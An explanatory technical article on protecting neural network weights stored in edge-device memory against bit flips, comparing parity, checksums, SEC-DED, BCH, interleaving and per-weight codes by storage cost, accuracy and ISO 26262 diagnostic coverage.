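# Protecting neural network weights against memory errors on edge hardware: what it costs in storage and accuracy

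## Where weights are stored and what a flipped bit does

A neural network computes its output by multiplying its inputs by learned numbers, called weights, and adding up the products, layer after layer. After training, the device running the network only reads the weights, at least once per inference (one pass of the network over one input). Edge hardware means the small computers that run such networks where the data is collected, such as microcontrollers in wearables and sensors, and accelerator chips in cameras, cars and satellites. They keep the weights in ordinary memory, which sometimes returns a 0 where the device wrote a 1, or the reverse. Many of these bit flips have no visible effect, but a single flip in the wrong place can make the network useless.

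Protecting weights against flipped bits takes memory, and edge hardware has little to spare. Some designers attach check bits to every stored word. Others keep small signatures of the weights on the chip, or fit check bits inside the weights themselves. Still others protect only the bits whose loss does serious damage, or leave the memory unprotected and train the network to tolerate errors. The right choice depends on the kind of memory, what flips its bits, and the number format of the weights.

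### From flash to the multiplier

Flash memory keeps its contents without power, so it is well suited to storing a program and a trained network. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) holds each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor and is usually on a separate chip. SRAM (static random-access memory) holds each bit in a small loop of transistors on the same chip as the processor. SRAM is fast, but each bit takes up several transistors, so a chip has little of it.

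*te-comp* (Ngo, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a trained network into C code for microcontrollers. These chips typically have only 128 to 512 KB of SRAM and 512 KB to 4 MB of flash. The compiler therefore leaves the weights in flash as constant arrays and reserves one block of SRAM for the activations, the intermediate results that each layer passes to the next. For the MCUNet family of small image classifiers, which have 0.37 to 1.73 million weights, keeping the weights in flash saves between 370 KB and 1.73 MB of SRAM. The largest saving is more than three times the SRAM on the larger chips.

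*An Open-Architecture Dual-Core STM32-Based Neural Interface* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain interface built around a microcontroller with 2 MB of flash and 1 MB of SRAM. If a network is small enough, the processor reads its weights directly from internal flash. For larger networks, the device copies the weights from a separate flash chip into external DRAM at start-up, and the processor reads them from there as each layer runs. In both cases, the activations stay in fast on-chip memory.

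Accelerators with more SRAM can hold the weights themselves on the chip. Coral's *Edge TPU Compiler* documentation describes this for Google's Edge TPU, which has roughly 8 MB of SRAM. A small program writes the weights into SRAM before the first inference, and they stay there until another model needs the room. Layers that do not fit stream in from external memory at run time. The software decides whether to reload the weights by comparing a 64-bit token that identifies the cached model. It does not check the weights in this comparison, so a bit that flips in a cached weight can stay wrong for as long as the device keeps running the same model.

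Most edge networks use INT8 weights, which are 8-bit signed integers that share a scale factor. Once a weight reaches the processor, the processor multiplies it by an activation and adds the product to a 32-bit running sum. It then rescales the completed sum and clamps the result to the range −128 to 127. Because a convolutional layer slides the same small filter across an image, each weight contributes to many sums. Ngo's example layer has 48 by 48 output positions, so a single wrong weight can affect up to 2,304 sums.

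### Why weights collect more errors than activations

*In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* (Guan, Ning and colleagues, 2019) protects weights but not activations, partly because an activation is useful only during an inference, which usually takes milliseconds, while weights stay in memory and accumulate flips. If every bit has the same small chance of flipping in any given second, a weight stored for ninety days has about 800 million times the exposure of an activation that lasts ten milliseconds.

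That ratio somewhat understates how exposed activations are to memory errors, because while the device is busy, its activation buffer always holds data that a particle strike could corrupt. The bigger difference is how long the error lasts. The next inference overwrites a damaged activation, so the error spoils at most one answer, whereas a damaged weight is used in every later inference. Guan and colleagues also cite earlier work that found activations much less sensitive to faults than weights.

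A device that copies its weights from flash into DRAM reloads them at every restart, so if it reboots daily, a flipped bit in DRAM can do harm for at most a day. A microcontroller that reads its weights directly from flash has no clean copy to restore unless the designer has provided one.

### What flips a bit

The classic cause of a flipped bit is a particle strike, in which a particle passes through the silicon and deposits charge. The bit flips if the charge at a transistor exceeds a critical threshold. As transistors shrink, one strike can reach several cells. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) describes this as a shift from single-event upsets, which change one cell, to multi-bit upsets, which change a cluster of adjacent cells. Clusters are a problem for any scheme that can repair only one bit per group. The usual solution is interleaving,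 which assigns neighbouring bits to different groups so that each group contains at most one error.

Some bit errors result from undervolting, a design choice to run SRAM below its error-free voltage to save energy. Cells hold their state less reliably at low voltage, and the weakest fail first. The usual measure of the result is the bit error rate (BER), the fraction of stored bits that are wrong when read. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) cites measurements on SRAM from a 28-nanometre process in which accepting a BER of 10^-2 saved 71.6% of dynamic power and 46.9% of static power. At that rate, about one INT8 weight in thirteen contains at least one flipped bit.

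DRAM has troubles of its own, because its capacitors leak. The memory controller periodically rewrites every row to restore the charge, and a cell that loses its charge before its turn comes suffers a retention failure. Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues (2025), in *ColumnDisturb*, note that retention times vary between cells from milliseconds to many hours. They also note that cells storing a 1 as a full charge are much more likely to fail than cells storing a 0, so these errors have a preferred direction. (Some cells use the opposite encoding, which reverses it.)

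Reading one row of DRAM can also disturb its neighbours. In RowHammer, a program opens and closes an "aggressor" row many times, and bits flip in nearby "victim" rows that have not been accessed. In RowPress, the aggressor row stays open for a long time. Yüksel and colleagues found another variant that acts along the columns and can affect up to 3,072 rows. In one of the memory modules they tested, it flipped bits within 63.6 milliseconds, inside the normal refresh window. Disturbance can flip bits in either direction. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Architecture-Level Error Model*, explain that electrons migrate into or out of a cell depending on which side of it the aggressor's wire runs, and any one aggressor row lies on one side for half the victim's cells and on the other side for the rest. Attackers can also use RowHammer, since a program can trigger it on purpose.

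Flash wears out with repeated writes. *Design-Space Exploration of Distributed Neural Networks in Low-Power Wearable Nodes* (2025) puts the endurance of NOR flash, the type in many microcontrollers, at around 10,000 write cycles. This limit hardly matters for most networks because a device writes its flash once, at deployment (*What changes after deployment?*, 2026). It matters when a device keeps updating its weights or uses flash as overflow space for activations, since one write per second would use up 10,000 cycles in less than three hours.

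Heat, ageing and variation between chips make these problems worse. *RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) lists them alongside radiation and low voltage as causes of faults in edge accelerators. The rates at which these causes produce faults in real devices differ by many orders of magnitude.

Which remedies work depends on whether a fault is transient or permanent. A transient fault, or soft error, changes the stored bit but leaves the cell healthy, so writing the correct value back repairs it. The wrong bit stays in the weight until something rewrites it. A permanent fault leaves the cell stuck at 0 or 1, and rewriting does not help. A stuck cell does harm only when the correct bit differs from the stuck value.

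### One flip in an INT8 weight

To turn a trained weight *w* into an INT8 weight, Guan and colleagues use the common formula

q = round(127 × w / max|w|),

where max|w| is the largest absolute value in the same tensor, that is, the same block of weights. Suppose the largest is 0.635. One integer step then stands for 0.005, and the stored number 5 stands for 0.025.

The stored form is two's complement, in which the eight bits count for −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number 5 is therefore 00000101. Flipping each bit in turn gives:

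| Bit flipped | Stored bits | New value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (counts 1) | 00000100 | 4 | −1 |
| 1 (counts 2) | 00000111 | 7 | +2 |
| 2 (counts 4) | 00000001 | 1 | −4 |
| 3 (counts 8) | 00001101 | 13 | +8 |
| 4 (counts 16) | 00010101 | 21 | +16 |
| 5 (counts 32) | 00100101 | 37 | +32 |
| 6 (counts 64) | 01000101 | 69 | +64 |
| 7 (counts −128, the sign bit) | 10000101 | −123 | −128 |

The size of the change depends only on which bit flips. If all eight bits are equally likely to flip, the sign bit accounts for about half of the average change (128/255), and the three lowest bits together account for less than 3%.

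A neuron with weights 5, −3 and 12 and inputs 40, 10 and 20 computes 200 − 30 + 240 = 410. Flipping the sign bit of the first weight changes it from 5 to −123, and the neuron then computes −4920 − 30 + 240 = −4710. The other two weights are intact but now have little effect on the result.

However, a single flip can move an INT8 weight by at most 128 steps, which is about the size of the largest weight in the tensor. In the example above, 0.025 becomes −0.615. That value is wrong for this weight, but another weight in the same layer could plausibly have it.

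### One flip in a BF16 weight

Floating-point formats have no such ceiling. BF16 (bfloat16) is a 16-bit format common in larger networks. It has one sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits *e* and seven mantissa bits *m*, and it represents the value

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × 1.m,

where 1.m is a binary fraction between 1 and 2. The weight 0.5 equals 2^-1 × 1.0, so its exponent field holds 126, or 01111110, and its mantissa bits are all zero. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, use this same number to show how far apart the outcomes lie. A selection of the sixteen possible flips:

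| Bit flipped | Exponent field | New value | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 126 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Top exponent bit (counts 128) | 254 | 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38 | 2^128 |
| Next exponent bit (counts 64) | 62 | 2^-65, about 2.7 × 10^-20 | 2^-64 |
| Lowest exponent bit (counts 1) | 127 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Top mantissa bit | 126 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 126 | 0.50390625 | about 1.008 |

Bit flips in the mantissa do little harm. The mantissa encodes a factor that is always at least 1. Flipping its top bit changes that factor by 1/2, flipping the next bit changes it by 1/4, and so on, so a single flip changes the weight by at most half its value. Even flipping all seven mantissa bits would change the weight by less than its value.

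Flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides the weight by a power of two. The factor is 2 for the lowest bit, then 4, 16, 256 and so on, up to 2^128 for the highest. When a flip multiplies a weight by 2^128, the weight's product with almost any input is far larger than the rest of the sum. If the weight is between 1 and 2, flipping the highest bit changes its exponent field from 127 to 255, which BF16 reserves for infinity and "not a number".

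Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, while it answered multiple-choice questions. Flips confined to sign or mantissa bits had no significant effect on accuracy until the bit error rate (BER) reached 10^-5. When only the top exponent bit could flip, a BER of 10^-11 produced about 1.5 flips per trial on average, and accuracy fell to near chance in 10 of 100 trials. The run involved some 156 billion activations, and nearly all the flips landed on those, so the results are better evidence about the number format than about stored weights.

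### Why most weights are near zero, and why upward flips hurt more

Most trained weights are small, with a few outliers. Training usually starts from small random values of both signs, and many training recipes penalize large weights. A neuron may also add up hundreds or thousands of products, so large weights would quickly push the sum out of range. INT8 makes the crowding near zero more visible, because the largest weight in the tensor sets the scale for all the others.

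Guan and colleagues measured how far INT8 weights lie from zero in nine image classifiers. In ResNet18, 99.66% of the weights lie within 32 steps of zero, and only 0.02% are 64 or more steps away. In SqueezeNet, a much smaller network designed for mobile devices, the figures are 95.16% and 0.22%. In all nine networks, more than 99% of the weights lie within 64 steps of zero, so almost every weight needs fewer than 8 bits.

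The most damaging flip in a small BF16 weight is in the top exponent bit, which is 0 for any magnitude below 2. Flipping it to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^128, so 0.01 becomes about 3.4 × 10^36. Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 instead shrinks the weight towards zero, and the error is no larger than the original weight. Networks generally tolerate the loss of a small weight because it removes only one small term from a long sum. Some protection schemes rely on this and deliberately set damaged weights to zero.

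Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, found the same asymmetry with stuck bits. They used FP16, a 16-bit format with a shorter exponent, and corrupted intermediate results rather than stored weights. When 5% of the numbers had their lowest exponent bit stuck at 1, a language model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose thirtyfold. When 0.1% of the numbers were affected, it rose by 5%. When the same bit was stuck at 0, the damage was negligible at every rate they tried.

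In INT8, "upward" has to mean away from zero, because a flip from 1 to 0 can also increase a weight's magnitude. Small positive weights begin with a run of 0s and small negative weights with a run of 1s. The number −5 is 11111011. If bit 6 flips from 1 to 0, the weight becomes −69, just as a flip from 0 to 1 in the same place turned 5 into 69. A memory whose cells fail mostly from 1 to 0 therefore can still move a small negative INT8 weight far from zero, even though such failures do fairly little damage in the exponents of BF16 weights.

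### Parity, checksums and codewords

The simplest protection is a parity bit, which records whether a group of bits contains an odd or an even number of 1s. The weight 5, stored as 00000101, has two 1s, so its parity bit is 0. If any one bit flips, the count becomes odd and no longer matches the parity bit, which reveals the error. Parity cannot show which bit flipped, and it misses any even number of flips because they leave the parity unchanged. One parity bit for each INT8 weight adds 12.5% to the storage.

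A checksum covers a larger group with one number, often a plain sum. For example, the weights 5, −3 and 12 sum to 14. If the 5 turns into −123, the sum drops to −114. The difference of −128 shows how much the sum changed, but not which weight caused it. Errors can also cancel, as when a gain of 64 in one weight hides a loss of 64 in another.

Crossing two sets of checksums locates the error. Hemaram, in *Low-Overhead Fault-Tolerant Techniques for Emerging Memories and Computing Paradigms*, describes this arrangement for matrix calculations, and it works equally well on nine stored weights:

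| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 5 | −3 | 12 | 14 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 7 | −2 | 5 |
| **Row 3** | 4 | 1 | −6 | −1 |
| **Column sum** | 9 | 5 | 4 | |

Suppose bit 6 of the weight 7 flips, changing it to 71. Row 2 and column 2 now each add up to 69 instead of 5, while the other four sums are unchanged. The damaged weight must be where row 2 and column 2 cross, and subtracting the excess of 64 restores the 7. Six sums for nine weights is a large storage overhead, but the overhead shrinks as the grid grows. A grid of 32 by 32 INT8 weights needs 64 sums for 1,024 weights, and if each sum keeps only its lowest eight bits, the extra storage is 6.25%.

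Error-correcting codes can correct individual flipped bits. The encoder computes check bits from a block of data bits and stores the two together as a codeword. Only some bit patterns are valid codewords. When the memory returns an invalid pattern, the decoder looks for the valid codeword that differs from it in the fewest bits.

The smallest example stores one data bit three times, so the valid codewords are 000 and 111. If 000 comes back as 010, the decoder corrects it to 000, which is one change away, because 111 is two changes away. If two bits flip and 000 comes back as 110, the decoder wrongly picks 111 and gives no warning. The number of places in which two codewords differ is their Hamming distance. As Hemaram explains, a code whose codewords all differ in at least *d* places can correct any (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down. The threefold code has d = 3 and can correct one error, while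 a group of bits with a parity bit has d = 2 and can't correct any.

Storing everything three times usually takes too much memory, so practical codes have each check bit cover many data bits. SEC-DED, the standard code for computer memory, corrects any one wrong bit in a codeword and detects any two, and it needs only 8 check bits for every 64 data bits.

### Three ways to state the cost

Published schemes report their storage overhead in bytes, as a share of the weights, or as a share of on-chip memory, and the same scheme can look very different in each. For example, the largest of the MCUNet classifiers that Ngo compiled has 1.73 million INT8 weights, which take up 1.73 MB. If a protection scheme kept 8 KB of signatures for it in SRAM, the overhead would be about 0.5% of the weights. The same 8 KB would be about 6% of the 128 KB of SRAM that *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning*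 (2025) gives for the STM32L475, a popular microcontroller, and 25% of the 32 KB of fast data memory that Google's *Coral NPU datasheet* lists for a small accelerator core.

| Measure | Overhead of 8 KB |
|---|---|
| Share of the weights (1.73 MB) | 0.5% |
| Share of SRAM, Edge TPU (about 8 MB) | 0.1% |
| Share of SRAM, large microcontroller (512 KB) | 1.6% |
| Share of SRAM, STM32L475 (128 KB) | 6.3% |
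| Share of fast data memory, Coral NPU core (32 KB) | 25% |

The scheme needs memory equal to only half a percent of the size of the weights, but on the smallest chip that is a quarter of the SRAM, which also has to hold the activations. These shares are on the low side because they are based on the total SRAM. As *What changes after deployment?* notes, the firmware, the program stack and other running software already use a good part of it.

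For check bits stored next to the weights, overhead is still best given as a percentage of weight storage, because the two grow together. SEC-DED at 12.5% would add about 216 KB to this network, which is tolerable in a 4 MB flash but more than the STM32L475's total SRAM.

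## Checking every bit equally with error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code treats all bits the same, whatever they represent. The memory controller computes check bits when it writes a block and tests them when it reads the block back. If any one bit in the block or its check bits flips, the processor still receives the correct data. This guarantee follows from the arithmetic of the code, so it still holds when the model, number format or training data changes. The same circuit can protect an INT8 classifier, a BF16 language model and the program code stored beside them, and it computes new check bits whenever a manufacturer's weight update is written to memory.

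Protecting every bit requires no retraining and leaves the network's error-free accuracy unchanged. It also avoids the testing needed to show that errors in unprotected bits would be harmless. To support leaving some bits unprotected, Mubarik and colleagues, at the chipmaker AMD, examined sixteen models and made more than 870 fault-injection runs. Wang, Niknia and colleagues (2023) propose a lower-overhead scheme in *Tolerance of Siamese Networks (SNs) to Memory Errors*, but acknowledge that error-correcting codes are flexible and require no changes to the network. They object mainly to the extra storage, which they put at 10% to 20%.

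### How many check bits a block needs

Suppose a block has *k* data bits and *r* check bits. On reading, the decoder repeats the *r* parity checks, each of which passes or fails, so there are 2^r possible outcomes. One outcome has to mean "no error". Each of the k + r stored bits also needs an outcome of its own, so that the decoder can tell which bit flipped. Correcting one error therefore takes the smallest *r* for which

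2^r ≥ k + r + 1.

SEC-DED adds one more bit, the parity of the whole codeword, to distinguish two flipped bits from one. For 64 data bits, r = 6 check bits are too few because they give only 64 outcomes for 71 cases. With r = 7, the check bits give 128 outcomes for 72 cases, and the extra parity bit brings the total to 8 check bits. The last column applies each overhead to the 1.73 MB image classifier from the MCUNet family.

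| Data bits | INT8 weights per block | Check bits | Storage overhead | Extra storage for 1.73 MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 5 | 62.5% | 1,081 KB |
| 16 | 2 | 6 | 37.5% | 649 KB |
| 32 | 4 | 7 | 21.9% | 378 KB |
| 64 | 8 | 8 | 12.5% | 216 KB |
| 128 | 16 | 9 | 7.0% | 122 KB |
| 256 | 32 | 10 | 3.9% | 68 KB |

Doubling the block size adds only one check bit, so it nearly halves the overhead. But each codeword can correct only one error, whatever its length. A 256-bit block can correct one error across 32 weights, while separate 8-bit blocks could correct one error in each weight.

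Long blocks also slow down partial writes in ordinary computing. To change one byte, the controller has to read the whole block, correct it, insert the new byte, recompute the check bits and write everything back. *An LPDDR4 Safety Model for Automotive Applications* (Steiner, Kraft and colleagues, 2021) describes this read-modify-write sequence in LPDDR4, a low-power DRAM common in cars. Network weights largely avoid this slowdown because between updates the device only reads them, usually in long runs.

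The layout of the memory can also make a code use more storage than the table suggests. Steiner and colleagues model a system that keeps SEC-DED check bits in the same DRAM as the data. Each access to a memory bank delivers 128 bits, of which their simple layout uses 72 for one codeword and wastes the other 56. The code itself needs 12.5% extra storage, but with this layout the system loses half its capacity. Spreading codewords over several accesses would recover much of that capacity but make failure behaviour more complicated.

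### Decoding one weight

The smallest block in the table shows how decoding works. Number the positions from 1 to 12. Positions 1, 2, 4 and 8 hold check bits, and the other eight hold the weight. The weight 5, or 00000101, looks like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | check | check | bit 0 | check | bit 1 | bit 2 | bit 3 | check | bit 4 | bit 5 | bit 6 | sign bit |
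| Value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each check bit covers every position whose number includes the check bit's own position when written as a sum of powers of two. For example, checks 8 and 4 cover position 12 because 12 is 8 + 4, and checks 2 and 1 cover position 3. The encoder sets each check bit so that its group contains an even number of 1s. A thirteenth bit, here 0, makes the total number of 1s even.

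Now the sign bit flips, and 5 becomes −123. Checks 8 and 4 fail, while checks 2 and 1 pass. The numbers of the failed checks add up to 12, the position of the error. This sum is called the syndrome. The total number of 1s has become odd, which fits a single flip, so the decoder inverts position 12 and returns 5.

If bit 6 flips as well, the syndrome is 7, but the total is even again. A nonzero syndrome with an even total means two errors, and the decoder reports them without trying to correct them. Without the thirteenth bit, the decoder would have flipped bit 7, which was correct, and returned a weight with three wrong bits.

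A third flip, in bit 0, makes the total odd and the syndrome 4. The decoder treats this as a single error in check bit 4, inverts that bit and outputs the weight as corrected, with a value of −60.

Some triple errors are detectable because they produce a syndrome that matches no bit position. For example, flips in positions 10, 11 and 12 produce the syndrome 13, but the code has only twelve positions. Buch (2023), in *Error Detecting and Correcting Codes for DRAM Functional Safety*, points out that a decoder needs additional logic, which a textbook design may lack, to detect these errors. For the widely used Hsiao version of SEC-DED with 64 data bits, Steiner and colleagues report that the decoder miscorrects about 56% of triple errors.

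### Where the guarantee ends

If bits flip independently at a BER of *p*, the chance that a 72-bit codeword contains two or more flips is

1 − (1 − p)^72 − 72p(1 − p)^71.

The 1.73 MB classifier fills about 216,000 such codewords.

| BER | Chance of two or more flips in a codeword | Expected number of such codewords |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 2.6 × 10^-9 | 0.0006 |
| 10^-4 | 2.5 × 10^-5 | 5.5 |
| 10^-2 | 0.16 | 35,000 |

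At a bit error rate of 10^-6, the memory holds about 16 flipped bits, and SEC-DED almost always corrects all of them. At 10^-4, it holds about 1,560, of which around 11 remain uncorrected. At 10^-2, a rate that designers sometimes accept in undervolted SRAM, a flipped bit has only a 49% chance of being alone in its codeword, so SEC-DED fails to correct about half of the flips.

Block length matters most in the middle row, where the bit error rate is 10^-4. At that rate, the same network would contain an average of 1.4 codewords with multiple errors if it were stored in 8-bit blocks, and 19 if it were stored in 256-bit blocks.

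Particle strikes at ground level cause errors at far lower rates than any of these. Mubarik and colleagues model an 8 MB SRAM at 1,000 FIT per megabit, where FIT means expected failures per billion hours. Without protection, the memory's error rate is 64,000 FIT, or one error every 1.8 years. With SEC-DED, the uncorrectable error rate is about 0.004 FIT, or one every 28.5 million years. The rate can be this low only if two flips in the same codeword come from separate strikes. If just 1% of strikes flipped two bits of one codeword, the uncorrectable error rate would be 640 FIT.

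### Clustered upsets: interleaving or a stronger code

In two-way interleaving, neighbouring cells belong alternately to codewords A and B, so a strike on two adjacent cells causes one error in each, and SEC-DED corrects both. A strike on three adjacent cells can cause two errors in A and one in B, and SEC-DED can't correct two errors in the same codeword. Three-way interleaving adds a codeword C, so the same strike causes one correctable error in each codeword.

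The other remedy is a stronger code, such as a BCH code (named after Bose, Chaudhuri and Hocquenghem), which can correct several errors anywhere in a codeword. A version that corrects two errors in 64 data bits needs 14 check bits, an overhead of 21.9%, compared with 12.5% for interleaved SEC-DED. Mubarik and colleagues compared the options by the share of clusters they correct and the circuit area they need.

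| Scheme | Two-bit clusters corrected | Three-bit clusters corrected | Area relative to BCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-DED | 0% | 0% | about 25% |
| SEC-DED, two-way interleaving | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| SEC-DED, three-way interleaving | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Double-error-correcting BCH | 100% | 52% | 100% |

Three-way interleaving handles three-bit clusters better than the BCH code and uses less area. Mubarik and colleagues recommend two-way interleaving as the default and three-way where radiation makes larger clusters likely. Interleaving itself requires only wiring. The extra area probably comes from running two or three decoders in parallel, since two-way and three-way interleaving take a little over two and three times the area of plain SEC-DED, respectively.

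The zeros in the first row somewhat understate how many clusters plain SEC-DED can correct. In a second model of an SRAM with 4,096 words, Mubarik and colleagues found that it corrected 52% of two-bit clusters, 28% of three-bit clusters and 2% of eight-bit clusters, presumably because some clusters were split between two codewords. An interleaved layout corrected every cluster of up to eight bits.

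Both models contain only contiguous clusters, which interleaving is designed to handle. Interleaving doesn't help against independent flips, because it leaves the average number of errors per codeword unchanged. The BCH code does help against them, and at a BER of 10^-4 it cuts the chance of an uncorrectable codeword from about 1 in 39,000 to 1 in 13 million. At 10^-2 the chance falls from 16% to 4.4%, which still leaves thousands of uncorrectable codewords in a small network. Interleaving therefore suits memory whose errors come mainly from radiation, while BCH is more useful under mild undervolting.

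### One codeword for each weight

Two published schemes use the shortest blocks, giving each weight its own codeword. *DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) was designed to protect against bit-flip attacks, in which an attacker flips a few chosen bits to ruin or steer the network's output.

| Original weight | Stored codeword | Minimum Hamming distance | Storage overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
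| 4 bits | 7 bits | 3 | 75% |
| 4 bits | 8 bits | 4 | 100% |
| 4 bits | 9 bits | 4 | 125% |
| 8 bits | 12 bits | 3 | 50% |
| 8 bits | 13 bits | 4 | 62.5% |
| 8 bits | 14 bits | 4 | 75% |

DeepNcode assigns codewords to numbers in a new way. Velčický and colleagues ran 7,500 simulated attacks of three published types and recorded how the weights changed. In 8-bit networks, 80.4% of the changes involved the sign bit, so they gave numbers that differ only in the sign bit codewords that differ in as many bits as the code allows. In plain 4-bit storage, one flip turns 0 into −8. In their 7-bit code, 0 is 0000000 and −8 is 1111111, so the same change takes seven flips. By this count, the average attack needed 6.6 to 7.6 times as many flips on 4-bit networks and 11.3 to 12.4 times as many on 8-bit networks. The networks needed no retraining and lost no accuracy.

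These multiples are optimistic because Velčický and colleagues counted the flips needed to reproduce, in coded weights, the changes that attacks had made to unprotected ones. An attacker who knows the code would look for changes that need fewer flips. Turning 0 into −7 does almost as much damage as turning it into −8, and their distance table shows that it takes only three flips. The code guarantees only its minimum distance, which is 3 or 4. If the decoder of a distance-3 code corrects single errors, two flips are enough, because the decoder then makes the third.

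Decoding took 0.31 milliseconds for a small 4-bit image classifier (ResNet-20) on a desktop processor, against 0.83 milliseconds for one inference, so decoding before every inference adds about 37% to the running time. Longer codewords made almost no difference to the decoding time. Velčický and colleagues argue that decoding once every thousand inferences would be enough, because RowHammer is slow. They assume 0.31 flips per second and allow 11 seconds for an attack that needs about 36 flips, although 36 flips would take almost two minutes at that rate. Storage is a larger problem, because a device that decodes only occasionally has to keep an unprotected, decoded copy of the weights in between, which may not fit on a microcontroller.

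Raji, Zaree and Soroush (2025), in *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs*, apply SEC-DED to each 16-bit weight. They also set the whole weight to zero when the decoder detects two flipped bits, which it cannot repair. The six check bits add 37.5% to the storage. They report a hardware overhead of 47.5%, of which zeroing accounts for only half a percentage point, and no time overhead. They tested LeNet, a small digit recognizer with 80,680 weights. Its error-free accuracy is 98.9%, and guessing would score about 10%.

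| BER | No protection | SEC-DED alone | SEC-DED with zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 23.3% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| 10^-3 | 9.8% | 66.5% | 98.9% |
| 10^-2 | 9.9% | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| 10^-2, at most two flips per weight | 10.0% | 9.9% | 98.7% |

At a bit error rate of 10^-3, only about ten to twenty weights in the whole network would contain two or more flipped bits. With SEC-DED alone, these weights reduced accuracy by a third, because the decoder detected the errors but left the weights uncorrected. Setting them to zero fully restored accuracy.

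At a BER of 10^-2, roughly one weight in a thousand has three or more flips, and the decoder miscorrects many of these weights. Accuracy is 14.0% when they are included and 98.7% when no weight may receive more than two flips. Raji and colleagues highlight an accuracy gain of more than 300% at a BER of 10^-1, but this too depends on the two-flip limit, and accuracy even then is 31%. Their results at that rate without the limit include a value of 0.992, apparently a misprint for 0.0992, since faults in either half of the network alone already reduced accuracy to chance.

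Short blocks also limit how many weights are lost to a double error, an advantage that the storage figures don't include. When a decoder finds two errors in a codeword, it cannot tell which bits are wrong, so zeroing has to clear the whole codeword. This removes one weight if each weight has its own codeword, compared with eight in the usual 64-bit block.

### What safety standards ask of memory

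In a car, detecting an error can matter more than correcting it. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, grades systems by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, the strictest. Steiner and colleagues explain that a car that detects a memory failure can enter a safe state, such as handing over control or stopping. The standard therefore requires diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous faults that a safety mechanism detects. According to the online guide *Safety Mechanisms in ISO 26262* (2026), coverage counts as low from 60%, medium from 90% and high from 99%.

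Buch derives the coverage of a single-error-correcting code for arbitrary multi-bit errors. With *d* data bits and *e* check bits, it is

1 − (d + e + 1) × 2^-e.

The subtracted part is the share of all bit patterns that are either valid codewords, which the decoder accepts, or one flip away from a valid codeword, which it "corrects". For the standard code with 64 data bits and 8 check bits, the result is 71.5%, near the bottom of the low band. The overall parity bit lets the decoder detect nearly all errors with an even number of flips, so most of the errors it misses have an odd number.

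If the decoder only detects errors, the same 8 check bits reach 99.6% detection. Correction lowers this rate because the decoder can no longer report a pattern as a serious fault if it treats that pattern as repairable. Extra check bits can offset the loss. Buch's example protects 256 data bits with 16 check bits, six more than SEC-DED requires, and reaches 99.58% while still correcting single errors. It needs 6.25% extra storage, half as much as the standard code.

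How much this matters depends on how often faults hit several bits. In a 64-gigabit LPDDR5X DRAM chip, Buch attributes about 70% of the failure rate to single-bit errors. The other 30% comes from multi-bit errors and addressing errors, in which the chip returns data from the wrong place. If SEC-DED catches all the single-bit errors and 71.5% of the rest, it covers 91.4% of faults. ISO 26262 sets targets of 90% for ASIL B, 97% for ASIL C and 99% for ASIL D, measured over the safety-related hardware as a whole. The 91.4% figure is consistent with the judgement in the trade publication Microcontroller Tips that conventional error correction for external DRAM may suffice only up to ASIL B.

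The estimate of 91.4% is generous, because an addressing error can return an intact codeword from the wrong address, which ordinary check bits do not detect. Errors inside DRAM may also be invisible to the rest of the system. LPDDR4 chips can correct single errors internally, using 8 check bits for every 128 data bits. Steiner and colleagues calculate that when two bits are wrong, this internal decoder adds a third wrong bit in about 17% of cases. In the other 83%, the decoder could detect the failure, but the chip has no way to report it.

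On-chip memory is easier to certify. Steiner and colleagues note that certification is routine for microcontrollers with their own SRAM and flash, and that some already reach ASIL D. A report for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes error-correcting codes as the typical built-in protection in commodity memories but criticizes gaps in their documentation.

### Protecting bits that hardly matter

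The main objection to uniform protection is that it covers many bits whose errors have little effect on the network's output. Wang and colleagues flipped bits in Siamese networks, which judge whether two inputs belong to the same class, with weights stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers. In 97.66% of trials, the predictions hardly changed. In the rest, an average of 37% of predictions changed. An exponent bit caused 99.42% of those cases, and the sign bit caused the others. The 23 mantissa bits, which make up 72% of each weight, caused none. The bits of INT8 weights differ less in importance, but the lowest ones still have little effect. Mubarik and colleagues therefore call uniform SEC-DED "unnecessarily conservative" for the intermediate results that a network computes.

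Mubarik and colleagues keep full protection for weights, however, because a lasting error in a weight affects every later inference. In the language model Llama-3 8B, sign-bit flips in BF16 weights raised perplexity from single digits to about 130,000. The researchers see promise in leaving the low mantissa bits of weights unprotected, but they expect each remaining bit to matter more as formats shrink. In 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats, they protect every bit.

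Certification is another reason to protect every bit equally. A manufacturer that left low-order bits unprotected would have to show that flips in them are harmless to its network, and show it again whenever the network was retrained or replaced. With uniform protection, the coverage calculation depends only on the code and the memory, so it stays valid when the network changes.

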